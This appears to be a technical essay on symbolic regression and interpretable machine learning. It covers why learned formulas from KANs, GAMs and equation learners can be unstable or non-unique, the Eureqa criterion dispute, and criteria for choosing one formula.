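*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this instability to the standard readout, which chooses a function for each edge separately. The paper gives two reasons. First, several functions often match a learned curve almost equally well once shifted and scaled, and the search for the shifts and scales can stop at a poor solution, so a small change in the network can change which function is chosen. Second, fitting each edge separately ignores the effect on the network's output, which can differ between functions that match a curve equally well.

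Their main remedy, greedy in-context symbolic regression, tests each candidate inside the network. The program takes the most important edge that is still a learned curve, replaces it with a candidate such as a sine, retrains the whole network for 100 steps and records the error on held-out data. It then restores the network and tries the next candidate. After trying them all, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next edge. With a library of 25 functions, this takes 2,500 training steps per edge, compared with 200 for each stage of the original training.

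Gated matching pursuit takes less computation and rules out most functions during training. Every edge starts as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions, and a penalty pushes the weights towards a single function. The program repeatedly drops the functions with the lowest weights until each edge has at most five. It then picks the one with the highest weight and can use the greedy method to check that choice against the others that remain.

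Sovrano and colleagues compared the methods on ten equations from the *Feynman Lectures*. They started from one reference setting and varied one thing at a time: the width of the network, the strength of the penalty or the number of pruning rounds. They also tried two kinds of edge function, the usual splines and sums of bell-shaped curves. The table gives the median squared error on test data across these settings. The equations have different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

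| Equation | Splines, edges fitted separately | Splines, greedy | Bell curves, edges fitted separately | Bell curves, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.9.18 | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | 0.00105 | 0.000337 |
| I.10.7 | 0.0736 | 0.00238 | 0.0452 | 0.00134 |
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 0.0331 | 1.03 | 0.0212 |
| I.12.4 | 0.000381 | 0.000141 | 0.000327 | 0.000147 |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 0.643 | 9.59 | 1.02 |
| I.34.1 | 0.0188 | 0.00272 | 0.0857 | 0.00209 |
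| II.6.15a | 0.00258 | 0.00237 | 0.00223 | 0.00239 |
| II.6.15b | 0.000222 | 0.000216 | 0.000067 | 0.000168 |
| II.21.32 | 0.00113 | 0.0000325 | 0.000048 | 0.000066 |
| II.34.29a | 0.000217 | 0.000672 | 0.0000305 | 0.000487 |

The headline result, a 99.8% cut in median error, comes from equation I.12.1, which gives friction as a coefficient times a force. The networks had two multiplication nodes, so straight lines on the edges would have been enough to represent this product. Separate fitting still turned the networks into formulas with a median squared error of 9.49. Part of the improvement comes from the bell-shaped curves, which cut the error to 1.03 on their own.

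Gains were smaller or absent on other equations. The greedy method had the lower median on nine of the ten equations with splines, but on only six with bell-shaped curves. On II.34.29a, it roughly tripled the error with splines and multiplied it by 16 with bell-shaped curves. On II.6.15a, the best method's median was only 13.6% below that of the standard readout, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the sweep, gated matching pursuit produced no usable results on four equations. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that the pruning removed good functions before the weights had separated.

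The standard readout's error varied widely with the random seed, which sets both the starting values and the data split. In three runs on I.13.4 that differed only in the seed, its error averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210. The greedy method's error averaged 0.735, with a standard deviation of 0.394.

These results measure prediction error. An auditor should not mistake low error for agreement between formulas, because a method could predict well in every run and return a different formula each time. Sovrano and colleagues compared the recovered formulas only by inspection, and they propose measures such as the number of edits needed to turn one expression tree into another as future work. The greedy method clearly makes bad readouts rarer on most of these equations, but there is still no measurement of how often two runs give the same formula.

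### Measuring whether edges have names

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, measure something that comes before agreement, namely whether the edges match any short formula at all. Their symbolic fidelity is the share of a KAN's active edge functions that a short expression matches within a stated tolerance. An edge is active if its output accounts for more than 1% of the variance at the node it enters and is not negligible compared with the network's output. An expression s matches an edge function φ if

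root-mean-square difference between φ and s ≤ ε × standard deviation of φ

which is the same as requiring R² ≥ 1 − ε². A tolerance ε of 0.01 therefore requires an R² of at least 0.9999, and a tolerance of 0.1 requires 0.99. In practice, Bagrow and Bongard search for sums of one, two or three basic functions, usually straight lines, squares and sines, each with its own shift and scale.

Bagrow and Bongard illustrate this with sin(x)/x for x between 1 and 15. The network has two edges, both fed by x, and one node that multiplies their outputs. It could learn sin x on one edge and 1/x on the other, as a reader would hope, or equally sin(x)/√x and 1/√x. Multiplying one edge by any curve that never reaches zero and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged. An ordinary KAN fitted the function accurately, but neither of its edges matched a basic function within the strict tolerance,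 so its fidelity was 0%. Bagrow and Bongard's own design, S2KAN, scored 100%.

That comparison used one random start, and S2KAN's library contained 1/x. Bagrow and Bongard then removed 1/x from the library and trained five S2KANs, all of which fitted the data well. In three, one edge was a pure sine and the other was a spline that matched 1/x with an R² above 0.9999. The other two used splines on both edges and split the function in a more complicated way. Five ordinary KANs were also accurate, but none of their ten edges came close to a sine or to 1/x. This is direct evidence that retraining can change the functions on the edges even when the target function, data and architecture stay the same.

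### Naming functions during training

S2KAN builds each edge from a menu of terms. The menu contains named functions such as x² and log(x + 1), sine and cosine waves, and an ordinary spline. Every term has a gate, which is partly open during training and fully open or closed afterwards. Training minimises

½·log(mean squared error) + β·k·log(n)/(2n)

where n is the number of training rows, k is the expected number of parameters behind open gates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is based on description length, which counts the cost of stating a model as well as its errors. A named function counts as one parameter and a spline as 15. With 800 rows and β = 1, a named function is worth keeping if it lowers the mean squared error by about 0.8%, while a spline has to lower it by about 12%. The network can therefore use a spline when nothing on the menu fits, but only if the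 gain is large enough.

Bagrow and Bongard tested S2KAN on four real datasets: aircraft wing noise, concrete strength, power plant output and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. The table shows medians over 30 runs, with three random starts for each of ten data splits.

| Dataset | Network | R² on test data | Parameters | Edges matched by one function, ε = 0.01 | Edges matched by up to three functions, ε = 0.1 |
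|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | KAN | 0.911 | 450 | 10.5% | 59.6% |
| | S2KAN | 0.912 | 104 | 22.4% | 91.3% |
| Concrete | KAN | 0.915 | 6,720 | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| | S2KAN | 0.894 | 76 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Power plant | KAN | 0.932 | 375 | 0.0% | 74.5% |
| | S2KAN | 0.937 | 37 | 35.5% | 92.9% |
| Superconductors | KAN | 0.696 | 450 | 0.0% | 33.9% |
| | S2KAN | 0.682 | 61 | 19.4% | 65.9% |

S2KAN had the higher fidelity on every dataset, with far fewer parameters and similar accuracy. But fidelity scores depend heavily on how fidelity is defined. The same ordinary KANs for the concrete dataset score 0% under the strict definition and 83% under the loose one, so a score means little without its tolerance and list of allowed functions. Even with S2KAN, only about a fifth of the active edges for the superconductor dataset each matched a single named function under the strict definition.

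Some of the matches are also fragile. A sum can follow a curve closely because two of its terms are large and nearly cancel. A small change in the curve may then change the coefficients a lot. Bagrow and Bongard repeated the search with a limit on the size of each term. Nearly 95% of the scores stayed the same, but for S2KAN on the power plant data, the share of edges matched within the strict tolerance by at most two functions fell from 64.3% to 46.4%.

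A network can have high fidelity and still be inaccurate. For sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1, one version of S2KAN had all its active edges matched by two functions but reached a median R² of only 0.804. An ordinary KAN of the same shape fitted the function almost perfectly, but its fidelity was 12.5%. For 2·sin(x)·cos(y), a small S2KAN closed every gate in all ten runs, which left no active edges to match, so its fidelity was 100% by convention.

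A reader can still misinterpret readable edges. Concrete normally gets stronger with age, and S2KAN's predictions followed this pattern much more often than the ordinary KAN's did. S2KAN predicted a drop in strength of more than 1 megapascal for 8.8% of 181 recipes, compared with 63.5% for the KAN. In one network that Bagrow and Bongard examined, the most important branch combined a straight line in the logarithm of age with two wave terms. This branch increases steadily from day 3 to day 365, because the waves cover only part of a cycle in that range, but a reader could take them to mean that the strength of concrete rises and falls in cycles. The branch may not keep rising after day 365.

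Bagrow and Bongard report how much the number of active edges varied between runs. For the concrete data, the middle half of the runs had between 58 and 64 active edges. They do not report whether the same terms appeared on the same edges, so only the sin(x)/x experiment links higher fidelity to more repeatable formulas.

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, go further and leave no splines in the network. Each unit begins with several weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and a mixture of named functions for each sum. As training proceeds, the mixtures sharpen. The program then keeps one sum s and one function f per unit, so that the unit computes

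A·f(γs + β) + B

with four adjustable constants, and training continues on the constants and weights that remain. The result resembles an EQL, except that training chooses the function in each unit.

On the simplest test, x², the network kept a linear function followed by a square and discarded the rest. On a harder target, sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4·cos(5x), it kept a square, three sines, a cosine and the function 1/(1 + x²), with a relative error of 0.8%. The network contains all the functions in the target but nests them in three layers, whereas the target is a quotient plus a cosine.

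The chosen functions can also change with the range of the data. Faroughi and colleagues trained the network on a reaction-diffusion equation whose solution is sin³(6x), which also equals (3·sin(6x) − sin(18x))/4. When x ran from −2 to 2, the six units of the first layer used one cosine, two exponentials and three squares. When x ran from −4 to 4, they used three sines, one cosine and two straight lines. Both networks were accurate, with relative errors of 0.06% and 0.9%.

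Faroughi and colleagues say the larger share of sines and cosines on the wider range suggests that the network was uncovering the right form. It may have been finding the right kinds of functions, but each network composes four layers of six units, and a list of its functions is still very different from the two sines that would suffice.

A similar change occurred when they fitted the motion of an oscillator over 20 and then over 50 units of time. The first layer changed from five sines and a straight line to four cosines and two sines. Much of that difference is harmless, because a cosine is a shifted sine and every function has its own adjustable shift. Replacing an exponential with a sine, as in the reaction and diffusion example, is a real change to the formula. In both cases the data changed along with the network, so these results do not show how much retraining alone would change the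 formula.

### The same problem with one curve per input

This kind of disagreement can occur without hidden layers. A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts by adding one curve for each input, which makes it a KAN without hidden nodes. GAMs are among the leading interpretable models, partly because the plot of each curve seems to show the whole effect of one variable.

If the data cover every combination of the inputs, centering is enough to make the curves unique, because each curve can be recovered by varying one input while holding the others fixed. When inputs are correlated, some of those combinations are missing. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area x₁ and number of rooms x₂, both measured on scales where they are nearly equal for almost every house. Then x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 3x₁ − x₂ all make nearly the same predictions for those houses. But an extra room raises the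 price in the first formula, has no effect in the second and lowers it in the third. For an unusual house with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the formulas predict 4, 2 and 0.

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared many algorithms for training these models on real and simulated data. They found that equally accurate models could have different or even contradictory curves. This result concerns the choice of algorithm, not rerunning the same one. They also found that models relying on only a few variables can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare subpopulations. They judged tree-based GAMs the most trustworthy.

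The finding about models with few variables matters for KANs because their penalty favours formulas with few active edges. In the house example, the penalty would favour 2x₁ or 2x₂ over x₁ + x₂, and the first two would fit the data almost equally well. A variable that an auditor finds in the formula could therefore be missing after retraining, with almost no change in accuracy.

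## Why data can fail to single out one equation

Even a program that returned the same formula on every run could return the wrong one, because different functions can agree wherever there are data. For example, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003 between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, but by about 1.6 at x = 3.

Every finite dataset leaves room for such rivals. If f fits measurements at x₁, …, xₙ, then so does

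f(x) + c·(x − x₁)·(x − x₂)·…·(x − xₙ)

for any c, because the added term is zero at every measured point. A search that favours short formulas discards most of these rivals, since the added term gets longer with each data point. It gives less protection against formulas like the cubic, which are short enough to compete.

Schmidt and Lipson encountered this problem with measurements of a real pendulum. When they removed sine and cosine from the available functions, their search returned ω² + k₁θ² − k₂θ⁴, where θ is the angle, ω is the angular velocity, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The correct expression has a cosine in place of the polynomial in θ. The two expressions nearly agree for moderate swings, but if the pendulum goes over the top and keeps turning, the polynomial falls without limit while the cosine repeats.

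### A formula for the planets with a ceiling

Kepler's third law says that the time a planet takes to orbit the sun grows as the 3/2 power of its distance a. In the 2025 benchmark by Aldeia and colleagues, a search on Kepler's six planets produced this formula for the orbital period:

1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

The formula has an R² of 1.00. The distances and periods are standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Of the formulas on the Pareto front, this one came closest to the true law in size and accuracy, but its form is wrong. Since tanh never exceeds 1, the formula never exceeds 1.98 + 0.78 = 2.76. Converted back to years, that limit is around 40, depending on which planets are used to compute the mean and standard deviation, and it is below the orbital periods of Uranus (84 years) and Neptune (165 years).

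The fit did not reveal this. The benchmark holds out a quarter of each dataset for testing, so the R² is calculated from one or two planets. More planets between Mercury and Saturn would not have helped much, because the formula follows the true curve closely over that range.

A reader who knows that tanh levels off, and that nothing in the solar system stops orbits from getting longer, can see the mistake in the formula. An ordinary neural network could have the same ceiling without anyone noticing it in the weights. But someone who saw tanh in a formula for bond prices might not know whether prices should level off.

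Missing variables are easier to spot, because a reader only has to check which letters appear in the formula. The benchmark's formula for the pressure of an ideal gas has an R² of 0.99 but leaves out temperature, and its formula for gravitational force has an R² of 0.90 but leaves out distance.

### One wave, two equations

Scientists often want an equation for how something changes, and here the data can fit two equations exactly. Let u be the height of a wave at time t and place x. Write u_t for its rate of change in time, and u_x, u_xx and u_xxx for its first, second and third derivatives along x. The Korteweg-De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, is

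u_t = −6u·u_x − u_xxx

One of its solutions is the soliton, a single hump that travels without changing shape:

u = (c/2)·sech²( (√c/2)·(x − ct − a) )

The soliton has height c/2 and speed c, and a sets where it starts. The one-way wave equation, u_t = −c·u_x, moves every shape at speed c without changing it, so the soliton solves that equation too. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* that a program given this soliton cannot determine which equation to select. Measuring the same wave more finely would not help.

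Data on a second soliton of a different height would distinguish the Korteweg-de Vries equation from the one-way wave equation. Under the Korteweg-de Vries equation, a soliton of height 0.5 moves at speed 1 and a soliton of height 2 moves at speed 4. Under the one-way wave equation, all waves move at the same speed.

Until someone measures that second wave, infinitely many other equations fit as well. On the first soliton, 6u·u_x + u_xxx − c·u_x is zero everywhere, so adding any multiple of it to the right-hand side of either equation gives another equation that fits. Scholl and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. They fix a list of ingredients, such as u and u_x, and a class of functions that may combine them. The equation is unique exactly when no function in the class, apart from zero itself, vanishes on the data. Their examples show how easily this condition fails:

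| Function in the data | Equations that it solves |
|---|---|
| exp(x − 3t) | u_t = −3u_x and u_t = −3u |
| 1/(t + x) | u_t = u_x and u_t = −u² |
| sin(x + t) | u_t = u_x and u_t = u_x + u² + u_x² − 1 |
| (x + 2t)·exp(t) | u_t = u + 2u_x and u_t = u + 2u_x + u_xx |

The first row can describe two very different physical processes. Under u_t = −3u_x the quantity drifts to the right, while under u_t = −3u it decays in place. The two look the same for an exponential curve, but a bump would drift without changing shape under the first equation and shrink in place under the second.

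The last row shows that whether the data single out one equation depends on which quantities the equation may contain. If only u and u_x are allowed, u_t = u + 2u_x is the only equation that fits, even among those built from exponentials and sines. If u_xx is also allowed, other equations fit too, because u_xx is zero for this function and any multiple of it can be added.

Uniqueness is harder to achieve when a larger class of functions is allowed. Among linear equations, it requires only that no ingredient be a weighted sum of the others. If any continuous function is allowed, the data must come arbitrarily close to every conceivable combination of ingredient values. If a single quantity u follows the equation u_tt = λ(t)·u + μ(t)·u_t, and the coefficients λ and μ may vary freely over time, one recording of u can never determine the equation. Adding u_t to λ and subtracting u from μ gives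 a different equation that fits the recording equally well, because the two extra terms, u_t·u and −u·u_t, cancel.

An auditor could misread a report that an equation is unique, because uniqueness depends on which equations were tested. When Scholl and colleagues tested the soliton against linear equations only, the one-way wave equation was the only one that fit. The ambiguity appeared only after they allowed products such as u·u_x. If the water followed the Korteweg-De Vries equation, an auditor relying on the first test would have accepted the wrong equation.

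### Testing for uniqueness

To run such a test on data, Scholl and colleagues make a table with one column for each ingredient and one row for each measured point. If some weighted sum of the columns is zero, the equation is not unique. The table's smallest singular value is zero exactly when such a sum exists. For exp(x − 3t), however, it came out as 10, because the program's estimates of the derivatives from the data were slightly off. Scholl and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with increasingly accurate estimates and check whether the value shrinks rapidly towards zero.

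They used data without noise. Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) calculate how far noise of a given size can move the singular values in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*. Their tests classify each case as unique, not unique, or undecidable at that noise level. For linear equations, the test recognised unique cases until the noise level reached 0.1, but ambiguous cases only up to about 10⁻⁵, even with accurate derivative estimates. For a wider class of equations, the limits were 10⁻⁶ for unique cases and 10⁻⁹ for ambiguous ones.

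With ordinary measurements, an auditor may be able to use the test to confirm that an equation is unique within its class, but will rarely be able to prove that it is not. This is because the smallest singular value is exactly zero in an ambiguous case, and even slight noise raises it above zero. The test's thresholds also depend on quantities that users have to estimate, such as how large the higher derivatives can get.

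In *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026) prove a theorem about what EQLs and ParFam, another network built from named functions, can recover under ideal conditions. They assume that the network can express a law that fits, the noise shrinks to zero, the measurements become complete, and training always finds the best solution. Under these assumptions, the network approaches a law that has the smallest penalty of all those that agree with the data. If several laws tie for the smallest penalty, the network may approach different ones as the data improve. The theorem guarantees recovery of the true law only if no other law fits the data.

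The function exp(x − t) solves u_t = a₁u + a₂u_x whenever a₁ + a₂ = −1, so data from it determine only the sum of the two coefficients. Given this function, the network returned a specific formula, −0.982u − 0.016u_x, which is close to pure decay (u_t = −u), although pure drift (u_t = −u_x) fits the data equally well. A penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients does not favour either answer, because their absolute values sum to 1 for −u, for −u_x and for any blend such as −0.5u − 0.5u_x.

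Finite data can blur even a unique equation. For (x + 2t)·exp(t), where the true law is u + 2u_x, the network returned

1.006u − 0.005u_x² + 2.116u_x − 0.535

The extra terms nearly cancel over the measured range, where u_x runs from 1 to about 20. At u_x = 100 they would add up to about −39.

Varied data make it less likely that several equations fit equally well. Morina and colleagues cite a recent result that a system's equations are, in general, discoverable from data only if the system behaves chaotically. But Schmidt and Lipson's work on the double pendulum, two arms joined end to end, shows that chaos may not be enough when an approximate law fits well. Their search returned conservation of angular momentum when the data covered only fast, chaotic motion, where the law is nearly true because gravity has little effect. With data from only slow swings in which the arms moved together,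 it returned small-angle approximations. It found the exact energy law after they combined the two datasets.

### The Eureqa dispute

The pendulum results made Eureqa famous, but critics questioned why the search had arrived at these laws rather than others. Schmidt and Lipson were looking for quantities that stay constant while a system moves, such as energy. Being constant isn't enough, because sin²x + cos²x equals 1 however a pendulum moves. They therefore compared the slopes each formula predicts with the slopes in the data. For example, if x² + v² stays constant for a mass on a spring with position x and velocity v, then changes in x² and v² must cancel, so dx/dv = −v/x. At x = 0.6 and v = 0.8, this predicts a slope of about −1.33, which the program can check against the measured motion.

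Schmidt and Lipson used this criterion to analyse motion-tracking data from pendulums and from masses on springs. They reported that the search found Hamiltonians, which here give the total energy, and Lagrangians, from which the equations of motion follow, "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". The program returned about ten equations of different sizes for each system, and Schmidt and Lipson picked the final one by hand. They report that in every experiment, the simplest equation after the largest jump in accuracy was an exact law.

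Hillar and Sommer objected that the published criterion for systems with more than two variables gives every formula the same score. In that version, Schmidt and Lipson treat two of the variables, x and y, as dependent on each other and take the slope dy/dx from the data:

δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)·(dy/dx)

δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)·(dx/dy)

The criterion divides the second line by the first and compares the result with the measured dx/dy. But the first line is always dy/dx times the second, so the result is always dx/dy. Suppose the measured dy/dx is 2. For f = x + 5y the two lines give 11 and 5.5, and for f = x + 7y they give 15 and 7.5. Both ratios are 0.5, which matches the data perfectly, although neither formula is related to the system. Schmidt and Lipson's supplement does this calculation for the energy of the double pendulum and presents the match as a check, but any other formula would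 also have passed.

This rule would not have favoured the energy in a search, so Hillar and Sommer suspect that the program used ordinary partial derivatives, as in the two-variable case. That version gives a perfect score to the energy H, but also to H², exp(H) and every other smooth function of H. They suggest that the limit on the size of the formulas may have led the search to H itself. They also show that the repaired criterion follows from Hamilton's equations of motion or, with the opposite sign, from Newton's second law, so the claim to have used no physics "appears to be false".

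Hillar and Sommer tested the published criterion and a repaired version on Schmidt and Lipson's data for a mass on a spring, using formulas of the form αv² + βxv² + γx². The published criterion was flat across these formulas, while the repaired one peaked at α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 3, which has the form of the energy. Hillar and Sommer recommend building Hamilton's equations explicitly into the criterion. This leaves only one energy formula, but users have to assume that the system obeys those equations and measure it in suitable coordinates.

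Hillar and Sommer first raised the objection in *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), the same year *Science* published the original paper. Schmidt wrote a rebuttal, and *Science* rejected Hillar and Sommer's technical comment.

Eureqa's energy formula for the double pendulum is correct, and *Software Scientist*, in Science News, reports that the software also reproduced the seven known equations for how yeast processes glucose. The objection is more damaging to the idea that the data determined the law. Even with the repaired criterion, the data cannot distinguish the energy H from H², so the choice between them had to come from the preference for short formulas and the final selection by hand. An auditor could not have determined from the published criterion why the search returned the energy.

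### Units and constraints

Prior knowledge can rule out some rival equations before anyone collects more data. In Kepler's case, units are enough to rule out the wrong formula. The function tanh takes a pure number, so the 0.66 in front of a has to cancel the units of distance. That would give the solar system a special distance at which orbits start to behave differently, but no such distance exists if only the sun's gravity matters. The only quantities available are then a and GM, the strength of the sun's pull, and their only combination with units of time is √(a³/GM), which is Kepler's law apart from a constant factor.

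This works only if the user knows which quantities matter. A program that can add constants with any units will accept the tanh. Checking units also cannot distinguish sin θ from θ − θ³/6, because an angle in radians has no units. Schmidt and Lipson warn that some ambiguity remains even when every constant except the known masses and lengths must be a pure number.

They suggest finding out what the constants mean by varying the system. They simulated 100 double pendulums with different masses and arm lengths, refitted the energy formula to each, and then searched for a formula for each coefficient. One coefficient came out as 19.6 divided by the length of the first arm, and 19.6 is twice the acceleration due to gravity. An auditor can check a coefficient like that against a known quantity, but not an unexplained fitted number. But this search can also turn up rival formulas.

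Symmetry can exclude formulas that units allow. A pendulum that makes a full turn is back where it started, so its energy formula must repeat every 360 degrees. This rules out the polynomial in θ but still allows a small cos 2θ term beside the cosine. Requiring the result to change sign when the angle does would not separate the sine from the cubic, because both have this symmetry.

Constraints on a curve's shape must also be chosen to exclude the wrong formulas. Requiring the orbital period to rise with distance would not exclude the tanh formula, which rises everywhere. Requiring each equal step outward to add more time than the last would exclude it, because the formula begins to flatten between Jupiter and Saturn. Many other curves that steepen with distance would still meet this second requirement, but the auditor could use a program to check it over the whole range of inputs, including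 where there are no data.

Morina and colleagues tested a constraint on the Brusselator, a model of two chemicals that react and spread. They required spreading to be a separate term, so the program could not multiply it by a concentration. The program then estimated both rates of spreading accurately in the two easier versions of the model, but failed for one of the chemicals in the hardest version.

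A wrong constraint can exclude the true equation. When Morina and colleagues allowed only terms of degree two, the network could not express the model's cubic term, u²v. Its errors stayed high however good the data were, which showed that the constraint was wrong. But if someone allowed only linear equations and measured a single soliton, the errors would not reveal the mistake, because the one-way wave equation fits a single soliton perfectly.

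### Choosing the next measurement

When two candidates remain, the most useful measurement is usually one where their predictions differ most relative to the measurement error. If measurements of the sine have random errors of about 0.01, it would take about 30,000 points between −0.5 and 0.5 to change the odds between the sine and the cubic by a factor of three, while one measurement at x = 3 would be enough to decide between them. Sahoo and colleagues used the same principle to choose among equation learners.

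The measurement must also vary the quantity that distinguishes the competing formulas. For the wave this is the height, and for the double pendulum it was the energy of the motion. An auditor who can read the formulas can identify this quantity by comparing them, and a program can search for inputs where their predictions differ. With an ordinary network, the auditor could still compare predictions but would know less about why they differ or where else to look.

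Such a test can eliminate a candidate, but it can't prove that the survivor is true, because a formula nobody has thought of may also agree with the survivor at the new point. Varied data don't guarantee a readable answer either. Morina and colleagues gave their program simulations of bacterial respiration from 80 starting points. One of the true equations is −xy/(0.5x² + 1) − x + 20, but the best of 15 runs returned a long fraction with y² in its denominator. The optimiser may have failed, or the data may have been ambiguous, and the experiment does not show which.

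Some measurements are impossible or unethical. Researchers can't create a larger hurricane to test a formula for catastrophe bonds, and it would be wrong to alter people's lives to see how a risk score changes.

### Reporting several formulas

If the data can't distinguish between the candidate equations, an analyst can report the whole Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class that predict about as well as the best one. A Pareto front is not a substitute, because it can omit an equation that fits almost as well but gives very different predictions outside the range of the data.

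Weights can show how plausible each formula is. One method calculates them from description length, which S2KAN's training is also based on. If the length is measured in nats, each weight is proportional to e^(−length), so three formulas with lengths of 40, 41 and 43 nats would get weights of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

The main benefit for an auditor is seeing which conclusions hold in every formula. It matters less which formula is true if a price rises with risk in all of them, and if the price falls in one, the auditor knows what to investigate. Averaging the formulas would hide this. With weights of 70% for the sine and 30% for the cubic, the average prediction at x = 3 is −0.35, which matches neither formula and is far from the correct 0.14.

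The weights also depend on modeling choices, not just on the data. The sine is shorter than the cubic only if it counts as a single operation, and it gets no weight if it is missing from the list of functions. When a tie is exact, as with exp(x − t), no finite list can include every equation that fits. The analyst can instead report that a₁ + a₂ = −1 and that the data do not determine how to divide this total between decay and drift.

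## The price of a simpler formula in accuracy

Most users eventually need a single formula, because a pricing system or a risk score can't run on a list of candidates. Someone therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable formula. The loss in accuracy depends on the data, how the analyst chooses from the Pareto front, and what they count as simple.

### Choosing one formula from the front

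Take again the front with formulas of sizes 3, 6 and 11 and R² of 0.80, 0.97 and 0.98. The elbow is the formula where the error drops most for each unit of added size. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), which uses PySR to model collisions between atomic nuclei, writes this as

score = −Δlog(MSE)/Δsize

MSE is the mean squared error, and each Δ is the change from the next smaller formula on the front. Since the error is proportional to 1 − R², the formula of size 6 scores ln(0.20/0.03)/3 ≈ 0.63 and the formula of size 11 scores ln(0.03/0.02)/5 ≈ 0.08, so the rule selects size 6.

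Users often adjust or overrule this choice. The nuclear physicists also required formulas to behave well over the whole range of the data. When several were about equally good, they took the one whose surface looked most like a neural network's. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026), a cosmology study, replaces PySR's choice with either the formula with the lowest error or the one at the elbow. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) reports that the shape of the front changes from problem to problem, so the elbow may be harder to find on some datasets than on others.

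The elbow rule can also never choose the smallest formula on the front, because that formula has no smaller neighbour. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo showed the consequence by running PySR with its default settings on data that scattered randomly around the constant 31. PySR never returned a constant at any of the four noise levels, with up to 1,000 points. An auditor reading one of the formulas it chose would see a relationship between input and output that does not exist.

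A second approach subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of size. Chu, Vishwanath and Ganesh (2026), in *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement*, rank candidates by R² − 0.002 × size. On the front above, the formula of size 3 scores 0.794, and those of sizes 6 and 11 tie at 0.958. A slight change in the penalty would break the tie, and nothing in the data determines which penalty is right.

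Description length avoids this arbitrary exchange rate by measuring fit and complexity in the same unit. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo approximate it as

BIC/2 − log p(m)

where p(m) is the probability that the analyst gives formula m before seeing the data, and BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. If the noise follows a bell curve, and leaving out terms that are the same for every formula,

BIC = N·log(MSE) + k·log N

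Here N is the number of data points and k is the number of fitted constants. The second term arises because the method averages over all plausible values of the constants, so a formula that fits well only when many constants have just the right values is penalized.

Suppose formula A has three constants and an error of 1.0, and formula B has six constants and an error of 0.9. The lower BIC wins:

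| Formula | Constants | MSE | BIC at N = 100 | BIC at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| B | 6 | 0.9 | 17.1 | −63.9 |

If both formulas were equally probable beforehand, A would be about five times as probable as B after 100 points. B would become more probable than A at 141 points, and overwhelmingly so by 1,000. The 10% difference in error is the same throughout, but it is less likely to be due to chance when there are more data.

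The term p(m) also matters, especially for small datasets. Complex formulas vastly outnumber simple ones, so giving every formula the same probability would put most of the total probability on complex ones. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo instead base p(m) on how often each operator appears in a collection of published formulas.

*A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of description length that includes a term for the formula's expression tree. This term is the number of nodes times the natural logarithm of the number of different symbols. The tree for 2.5·x₁ + sin(x₂) has six nodes and six different symbols, so its term is 6·ln 6 ≈ 10.8 nats. Encoding the constant 2.5 with enough precision adds to the total.

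Soltani and colleagues tested several criteria on seven known functions. For each function, they generated 100 noisy data points and mixed the true formula with altered versions that overfitted the noise. On average, the true formula ranked about 62nd by training error alone, 6th by BIC and 5th by description length. No criterion ranked it first for any of the seven functions. BIC and description length were also given the true noise level, which made the test easier than real work in that respect. Soltani and colleagues cite another 2026 comparison, by Ramlan and colleagues, which used 20 real datasets and found no criterion that worked reliably on all 20. Criteria that stressed accuracy often selected formulas that overfitted, and those that stressed simplicity selected formulas that underfitted.

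### What counts as simple

These rules need a measure of complexity, usually the number of nodes. This can differ for the same function, as three ways to write the standard bell curve show:

| Formula | Nodes |
|---|---|
| exp(−x·x/2)/√(2·π) | 12 |
| 0.3989·exp(−0.5·x·x) | 8 |
| 0.3989·0.6065^(x·x) | 7 |

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) introduces a program that tries every formula up to a given size. The program found this function with the constants 0.6065 and 0.3989. The shortest version is probably the hardest to recognise, since few readers know that 0.6065 is 1/√e.

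A formula's node count also depends on which operators are allowed. tanh(x) has two nodes, but if tanh isn't allowed, the program has to use something like 1 − 2/(exp(2·x) + 1), which has ten. The tanh formula for the planets would then grow from 10 nodes to 18 without changing its predictions.

A formula's size also depends on how repeated parts are counted. Let z = x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The formula z·z + z takes 10 nodes if z is defined once (five for the definition and five for its use), but 17 if z is written out each time. *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (2026), which searches for rules for restocking goods, counts the expanded structure and, separately, the fitted constants. Whether to expand repeated parts matters for KANs because a hidden node can feed several nodes in the next layer, and its formula then appears several times in the composed result.

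Researchers don't all measure formula size the same way. Aldeia and colleagues count nodes without simplifying the formula first, because algebra software sometimes makes formulas longer. Their formula for an ideal gas contains 1.64 − 0.89, and writing 0.75 instead would reduce its size from 14 nodes to 12. Chu and colleagues simplify before counting. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* had to recompute the sizes of another program's formulas before comparing them with its own.

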